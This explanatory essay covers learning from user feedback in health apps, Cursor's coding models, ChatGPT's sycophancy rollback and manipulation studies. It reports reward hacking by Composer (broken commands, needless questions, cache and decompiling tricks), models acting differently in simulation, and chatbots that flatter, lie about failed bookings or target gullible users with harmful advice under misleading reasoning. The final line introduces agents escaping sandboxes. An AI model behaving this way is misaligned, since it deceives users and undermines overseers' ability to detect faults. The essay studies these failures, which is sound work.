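Gazi and colleagues describe the use of reinforcement learning with people as a repeating cycle. The algorithm learns during a deployment, then researchers analyse the data and use the results to redesign it for the next one. They redesign it only between deployments because a clinical trial needs fixed rules. The algorithm may change the probability of sending a prompt as data arrive, but changing its reward or learning method halfway through could invalidate the trial.

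Analyzing the data between deployments can answer questions that the algorithm was not designed to answer. Researchers may find that one kind of message has no effect, that a sensor reading is useless, or that prompts help on the day they are sent but reduce use of the app a week later. They can then remove an action, add a variable to the state or change the reward. Pooling data across participants makes this analysis harder, because each person's treatment depends on what happened to the others, and standard statistical methods assume that participants are independent.

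Oralytics went through a short version of the cycle. The team tested an early algorithm on 10 people in spring 2023, then ran the final one in the main trial that autumn. HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, has gone through the cycle several times. It was deployed first with inactive adults in the American Midwest, then twice with people in the Northwest who had high blood pressure, and a fourth time with people in the Southwest who had obesity. For the fifth deployment, researchers drew a diagram of how a walking suggestion might affect activity and use of the app, so that the algorithm would have fewer relationships to learn from scratch.

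Each new group of patients differs from the last, and phones and sensors change too, so no version stays best for long. A health trial takes months or years to complete one cycle, whereas a company can retrain a coding assistant on its users' reactions in hours.

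## A coding assistant retrained every few hours on its users' reactions

A company with millions of users can see more reactions in an hour than a health trial collects in a year. Most developers of language models still train on fixed collections of text and on ratings from paid judges, and release a new model every few months. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The code editor Cursor is a test of part of this proposal, because its maker retrains models on users' reactions several times a day.

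### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton think that text written by people is running out as a source of progress, because developers have used up most of the high-quality data or soon will, and because a model that imitates people can't learn what nobody knows yet. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

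They want agents to have long streams of experience. A chatbot usually answers a question and carries little over to the next conversation. A health agent with such a stream could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, and accept a worse week if it led to a better year.

They also want grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. If an expert rates a cake recipe just by reading it, the agent can never find a recipe better than the expert can recognise. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward. So people can still provide the reward, as long as they react to what happened.

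No single measurement suits every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take in the user's goal and combine suitable measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for "improve my fitness". The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. In symbols, with φ for the parameters of the reward function and $F$ for users' feedback, this is roughly

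$$\max_{\phi} \; F(\pi_\phi) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{\phi}\right]$$

The agent learns to maximise the current reward, and the outer process changes that reward to make users happier with the resulting agent.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this could increase some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that stop reasoning in human ways may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adjust to broken equipment or notice that it is upsetting people. Developers can gradually correct a bad reward, for example when people worry that an agent is making too many paperclips. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow AI systems that improve themselves. This last benefit is weak for software because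 a user may react within seconds.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain's reward system produces social instincts such as compassion, answered them in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Byrnes argues that nothing in the proposed reward would make a very capable agent care about people for their own sake. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could alter the results, and one rewarded for satisfying users could deceive or pressure them. The outer process doesn't solve this, because a capable agent can also manipulate users' feedback.

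Developers usually deal with bad behaviour by changing the reward and retraining. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent is capable enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent would get more reward by behaving well while people are watching, or by preventing them from changing the reward.

The disagreement is mainly about whether warning signs will appear while people can still act on them. Silver and Sutton assume that the signs often will, though they concede that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. Their paperclip example doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, since it assumes an agent that lets people see the problem and fix it. Neither Silver nor Sutton appears to have published a reply to Byrnes.

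### When Tab should stay silent

Cursor's simplest learning system is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change to the code. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Bad suggestions interrupt people, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next. One remedy is a separate filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub's assistant Copilot had one in 2022 that calculated a score from 11 features of the situation and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, so it used a policy-gradient method with a reward for each outcome.

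Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance, $p$, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so showing nothing is better, while one with a 60% chance has an expected reward of 0.35. The same method works for any threshold τ, with a reward of 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection. A company that wanted fewer interruptions could set τ to 0.4, which gives rewards of 0.6 and −0.4.

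Tab only needs to learn which suggestions tend to get a higher reward than making no suggestion, so it doesn't have to be given $p$. The real reward is more complicated, because it also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates, but an example shows what these changes mean together. Say the old version made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new version, facing the same requests, would make 790, with an acceptance rate of 38.4%:

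| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Users would accept about as many suggestions as before and reject 30% fewer, so the main benefit seems to be fewer interruptions. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the accepted code was any better, because both the reward and the test counted acceptance.

### Releasing a version to collect data

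Tab's learning method needs on-policy data, meaning users' reactions to suggestions from the current version. After an update, the existing data comes from an older version. If the update makes Tab suggest whole functions where it used to suggest single lines, that data contains almost no reactions to whole functions. Cursor has to release the new version to collect them.

Importance sampling could keep the old records useful a little longer, but it multiplies a probability ratio for each token in a suggestion, as it did for each of a patient's treatment decisions. If the new version makes each of 20 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the old version did, the old reaction gets a weight of $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$.

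Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, Tab receives about 33 million in two hours, though it shows no suggestion for many of them. Each release is both a product update and an experiment, and users see the bad suggestions that exploration produces. These do little harm, because a bad suggestion distracts someone only for a moment and disappears when they keep typing.

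However, when Tab shows no suggestion, it gets no reaction from the user, so it has to keep exploring, like the cooling controller with its newly cleaned chiller. It will occasionally show a suggestion that it would do better to withhold.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a request, so it can do much more than Tab and also make bigger mistakes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), describe how Cursor retrains it on live use:

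1. People work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond. One round collects billions of tokens.
2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If it has not become significantly worse at anything the tests measure, Cursor releases it and the next round begins.

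The cycle takes about five hours, and Composer's weights stay fixed between releases. This keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The tests in step 4 protect users from versions that are clearly worse. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that CursorBench consists of tasks from the company's engineers. The requests are short and vague, and the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. Separate tests check how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. A model that never edited code would do very well on the second of these separate tests, so Cursor needs the other tests too.

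Tests also lose value if the model has seen the material before. CursorBench was supposed to avoid this because its tasks weren't public. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), about a later model, reports that the training data accidentally included an old copy of the company's code. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. (Composer 1.5 had already had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first Composer, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*.) The results were:

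| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

A live comparison like this is better evidence than any there was for the AI Clinician. But Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error, and the first two measures look a lot like the user reactions that a reward would count. They show that training moved behaviour a few per cent in the intended direction, but they can't show whether the software people built with Composer was better a month later.

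### Why simulation comes first

A coding assistant has to be useful before it can learn from live users. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* (2026), Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains that people won't use a bad model, so it would never get any feedback. Composer 2 therefore started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code and with a large amount of reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, and a separate service controlled internet access to limit outside effects.

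Simulation also lets the model try the same task many times. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure, mentions 16 or 128 attempts. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the four failures probably contain avoidable mistakes, which training can make less likely. If all 16 fail, the task may be too hard. A real user's request gets only one attempt, so a bad reaction could come from a bad answer, an impossible request or an impatient user. Only a large number of reactions can average out this uncertainty.

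Errors also do more harm in live use, because a strange answer wastes a customer's time. Dzhulgakov calls live learning the "cherry on top" of the simulated training.

Real users are valuable because they are the hardest part of the training environment to simulate. A virtual machine can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it can't reproduce the programmer. Cassano adds that the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and behaves differently there, using tricks that raise its reward. Training on real sessions removes this gap between simulation and reality.

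### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking during Composer's live training. Both let the model avoid negative rewards on difficult requests.

The first involved broken tool calls. Composer has to write a command in the right format to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, which seems a reasonable way to clean up data. But it meant that a broken command could never earn a negative reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success on some task. An honest attempt then earns

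$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$$

on average, while a broken command counts for nothing. Training made honest attempts at such tasks less likely and left the broken commands alone, so their share grew. Composer learned to produce them when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including broken commands as negative examples.

Tab's training deliberately gives silence a reward of zero, because people prefer no suggestion to a poor one. Giving a broken command the same reward created a loophole in Composer, because the user had asked for help and received none.

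The second hack was harder to recognise as a fault because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write, so it began to ask questions when an edit was risky. The reward never made further questions less attractive, and without a change, the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and adjusted the reward, and the share then stabilised.

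These corrections are small examples of what Silver and Sutton hope for. People found a bad reward, changed it and carried on, and nobody suffered lasting harm as far as Cursor reports. The corrections are weak evidence against Byrnes, who also expects them to work on agents that can't anticipate them. The broken commands and missing edits were both visible in the records.

### Do users catch a cheating model?

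Jackson and colleagues say that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit any flaw in the way Cursor collects and scores reactions. But they also claim that hacking is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which alerts Cursor to the flaw as a bug report would.

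Part of their argument is true by definition. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

Their own examples give little evidence that users caught the cheating. Monitoring revealed the excess of questions, and they don't say how they discovered the broken commands. Monitoring can also catch cheating in a simulator, where there are no users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to recover the interface it was meant to reconstruct. Cursor's monitoring tools found both tricks.

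The claim is still plausible for problems that people notice quickly. If the code doesn't run or Composer asks a pointless question, the user will probably complain or undo the edit. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, so that reaction can affect the reward.

A fault that surfaces later is different. Suppose Composer can't repair an error. It can say so, which disappoints the user and earns −0.2, or it can write a patch that merely hides the error. The patch earns 1 if the user is satisfied and −1 if the user notices the trick within the hour. With $d$ as the chance of noticing in time, its expected reward is

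$$(1-d) \times 1 + d \times (-1) = 1 - 2d$$

The patch earns a higher average reward than honesty unless $d$ is above 0.6. If 90% of users eventually discover the hidden error but only 30% do so within the hour, the patch's average reward is 0.4 and training will favour it. In this case, users are as unforgiving as Cursor says, but most discover the error too late to affect the score.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows that such delays are realistic. The study compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but that gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from programs that check code for likely faults rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%, and both increases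 lasted. The study also found that the accumulated problems slowed later work.

The study was done before Cursor trained Composer, and the developers could choose models from several companies, so it doesn't test live training. It does suggest that users can be pleased in the first hour with code that causes them problems in the third month. The code may also harm people who later use the software, for instance through a security flaw, and their reactions never reach Composer.

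Users can misjudge even the help they have just received. Simon Willison describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant here, and it is part of a wider problem with using approval as a reward.

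Cursor could wait longer before scoring an edit, but it needs fresh data. With a new version every five hours, a reward that arrived after 30 days would apply to a version 144 updates old. It would be more practical to keep a random group of users on an older version for several months and compare the quality of their code with other users' code. This wouldn't train the model, but it would show whether training on the fast rewards was making the code worse.

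### Corrections, engineers and longer tasks

Cognition, which makes the code editor Windsurf, has engineers interpret users' feedback rather than turning it directly into a reward. In one case, users reported that its model kept flagging bugs that didn't exist, because it hadn't looked up how the program defined a variable. The engineers gave the model tools for looking up definitions, added the same tools to its training environment and trained it again. This takes longer than an automatic cycle, but it gives the engineers a chance to work out why users are unhappy.

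*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that learns from what programmers write after a bad suggestion. It records the code on either side of the gap where the suggestion would go, then tracks changes in the gap until the programmer moves on. Another language model trims the gap's final contents to the length of a single suggestion, and the coding model learns to produce that text. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the gain kept growing as the researchers added data.

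A correction is more informative than a rejection because it includes a better answer. Corrections also don't have to be on-policy, because the training target is the programmer's own code, regardless of which version of the model made the original suggestion. Training on corrections is in effect supervised learning with examples from live use. The model copies its users' solutions, including any bugs they missed, so it has the limit that Silver and Sutton want to escape. Some of the higher acceptance may also come from the trimming, which is meant to keep suggestions short enough to check in seconds.

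Precise feedback matters more as agents take on longer tasks, because one bad command among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and calculated how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to move toward those probabilities without the hint. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication.

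Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data that included developers' interactions with agents. The Grok 4.5 announcement describes reinforcement learning in constructed environments and doesn't mention the live retraining cycle.

Live training will probably have to slow down. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. Cassano says Cursor has been shortening the cycle to make training more stable, but will have to lengthen it again for longer tasks. An agent that works on a request for eight hours can't get feedback on the result within a five-hour cycle.

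## A chatbot rewarded for its users' approval

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel, a symptom or a business idea usually can't test the answer the way a programmer can run code, and may approve of it simply because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a language model's tendency to flatter people and confirm what they already believe. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a version of ChatGPT because it was sycophantic, three days after finishing that version's release.

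### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short notice, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, describes the training and testing in more detail.

GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, had received five major updates in its first year. For each one, OpenAI trained the model on examples of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that were correct, helpful and safe, and for answers that users liked.

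The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Because the update combined them, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the reward based on the buttons.

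OpenAI did not publish the weights of its rewards, but an invented example shows how a new reward can weaken an old one that nobody has touched. Let $w$ be the weight of the thumbs:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

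The main reward prefers the candid answer throughout. But once $w$ passes one third, training makes the flattering answer more likely.

### Three days in April

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

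OpenAI acted on the good numbers despite the testers' unease. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls this the biggest miss of the episode. The A/B tests were also a poor check on this change because, as with Cursor's Tab, they partly measured the same user reactions that the reward was based on.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the rollback couldn't undo anything they had already done on the new version's advice.

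In its first notice, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- test every new version for sycophancy;
- give hands-on testing more influence, and let volunteers try some versions early;
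- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

### Hearts and goodbyes

An experiment at Meta gives cleaner evidence about this kind of reward because the researchers varied only its weight. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, and do so for about one answer in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model (a network that predicts a score) to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

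| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

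The 28% increase was from 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128, so the reward came from a tiny share of conversations. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm tone matters most and a wrong answer is hardest to notice. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

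The evidence suggests that people like some agreement but not unlimited flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model 8% higher for competence and 9% higher for moral integrity than other participants rated a less agreeable one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports average satisfaction scores of 4.41 for a baseline assistant and 3.76 for a deliberately objective one, but two versions designed to be more sycophantic also scored below the baseline. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose from critical to affirming answers, then fell when the answers became openly flattering. A model trained on such ratings would probably learn mild agreement, which is harder to notice than the flattery of April 2025.

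People can also approve of advice that harms them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such preferences change a model's behaviour. Take a question in which the user states a false belief. Let $p$ be the chance that the original model agrees with it, and β the strength of training. For weak training, the change in that chance is about

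$$\Delta p \approx \beta \, p(1-p)\left(\bar{r}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{r}_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where the last term is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. With $p = 0.2$, β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to about 24%. If the gap is negative, training reduces agreement. If the model never agrees to begin with, $p$ is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

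The researchers then measured the gap in publicly available reward models. The models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others, as the formula predicts. So a reward learned from people's preferences favours flattery often enough to matter, though not on every question.

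### Training on simulated users

Flattery is a fairly mild way to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' ratings could produce something worse. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round:

1. The model talked with thousands of simulated users, each with a problem or request that another language model had written.
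2. A further language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. A learning algorithm made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The conversations took place in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned |
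|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky | To leave out the dangers, so that the user went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

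Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets, and the trained model calls the plan clever. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

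In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would dislike being encouraged to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful wish, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly.

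The model learned to identify gullible users without being told who they were. In further tests with equal numbers in each group, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to use that instead. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to go by what they said next. It behaved harmfully towards 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

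The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so the reasoning could easily mislead a supervisor who read nothing else.

### What simulated users can show

Some of the settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and the designers scripted a good experience for users who followed bad advice. A simulated user also rates replies as its instructions suggest, whereas a real person may get suspicious, talk to a friend or stop using the chatbot.

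The experiments are strong evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will find manipulative strategies if the feedback rewards them, and that feedback from a small group of users can be enough. They don't measure how many real people give such feedback, or how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn to exploit it. Testing this directly would mean releasing manipulative models to vulnerable people.

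Records of real conversations provide some of the missing evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't fit their own values. The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

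In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate was below average where people had acted on the chatbot's words and often regretted it, for example after sending a message it had written. But it was above average where people had adopted a false belief. One would expect this if they hadn't noticed that the belief was false. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from other users.

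### Why an average hides the two per cent

Suppose a share $q$ of all ratings comes from vulnerable users. The change in the overall approval rate is then

$$\Delta = q\,\Delta_{\text{vulnerable}} + (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{others}}$$

If the model treats everyone else as before, the second term is zero. Approval among vulnerable users can't change by more than 100 percentage points, so with $q = 0.02$ the overall rate can't change by more than two percentage points.

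A more realistic change would be smaller. Say approval among vulnerable users rises from 40% to 90%, while approval among the others stays at 70%. The overall rate rises from 69.4% to 70.4%. An A/B test would need about 33,000 rated conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. Since approval went up, the company would probably count the change as an improvement.

Standard tests also failed to detect the misbehavior. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model that had learned to target 2% of therapy users, and its scores matched the original model's. The test questions didn't resemble the conversations in which it misbehaved.

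Because the model can give different answers to different people, training finds a pattern too small to show up in the average. Suppose encouraging a harmful wish raises approval by 50 points among vulnerable users and lowers it by 50 points among the others. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, encouragement raises average approval only when more than half of its users are vulnerable. A model that can tell them apart can encourage only the vulnerable users, which raises average approval however few they are. A smaller share means fewer examples to learn from, but the reward still favours the same behaviour.

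### The person as part of the environment

A chatbot's reward comes from a person, who is part of the environment and whom its answers can influence. A cooling controller has no such influence over how a thermometer measures temperature. The chatbot can raise its reward by giving better answers, by changing the person so that they become easier to please, or by exploiting a weakness the person already has, which is mostly what the therapy model did.

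Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover changes in the person. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action now depends on θ, and the action can change θ:

$$r_t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad (s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

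In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one earns +100. If showing nothing earns 0, the return over $H$ steps is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

That comes to 800 over ten steps. Any system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert Bob, even though he would have objected beforehand. He is satisfied afterwards, so nothing looks wrong in his ratings.

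Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it causes other problems. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that scores its answers by what a patient wanted at the start. If he began with unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences count, the earlier or the later ones. All eight either allow influence that people wouldn't want or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

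### Delayed feedback

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has some experimental support. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping chatbots using language models as simulated customers. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. The second chatbot could not raise its ratings just by raising expectations, because its sales talk did not affect the simulated outcome.

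The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Utility is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
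| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot, although it was far better for customers.

Delaying a rating helps when the user can easily recognise the mistake later, as with a television that has the wrong resolution. It helps less when the user never finds out, as with the Claude users who approved of conversations that had given them false beliefs. It could even do harm, because training for satisfaction over months would lengthen the horizon, and Bob's example shows how a longer horizon can make it worthwhile to change the user. Delayed ratings therefore seem most useful where the outcome is a fact that the chatbot can't influence.

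### Separate judges

Another option is to have someone other than the user score the answers. A model usually knows nothing about the paid judge who will rate its answer, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent judges do, because the people asking hold the mistaken belief expressed in the question.

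Williams and colleagues used a language model as a judge to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data, whatever the user's rating. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to discourage people from booking at all, which the judge was less likely to recognise as harmful. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data worked worse. Even when they made up 75% of the data, the therapy model remained harmful, although its scores on the public safety tests improved.

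A reward model can also be neutral toward harmful answers that it should penalize. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose the best. The chosen answers were harmful, by their definition, about as often as answers picked at random. That is better than following users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it wouldn't correct a model that already gave harmful answers.

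Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

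### Tests by user group

Reporting results separately for each group avoids the averaging problem. In the earlier example, approval among vulnerable users rose from 40% to 90%. A test on those users alone could detect that rise with roughly 15 people per version instead of 33,000. The testers would still have to read the replies, because approval could also have risen because the advice improved.

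Dividing the results of Meta's experiment by type of conversation showed that the extra hearts came mainly from emotional uses. But testers can only compare groups they have thought of. A company might check results for teenagers or for people who mention depression, but it is unlikely to check them for people whose favourite colour is red.

Williams and colleagues therefore recommend examining conversations like those the model trained on, which will contain any cue it has learned to use. A language model that read such conversations recognised most of the open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings, but often missed the subtler steering in the other two. Outside researchers can't run this check because only the developer has the conversations.

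## Software agents whose training sandboxes were connected to the internet

Unlike a chatbot that only writes text, a software agent runs commands, edits files and sends requests over a network, so it can directly damage any computer it can reach. Developers therefore train and test such agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that agents had reached the open internet from their sandboxes and broken into other organisations' systems.

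### A real computer behind a wall

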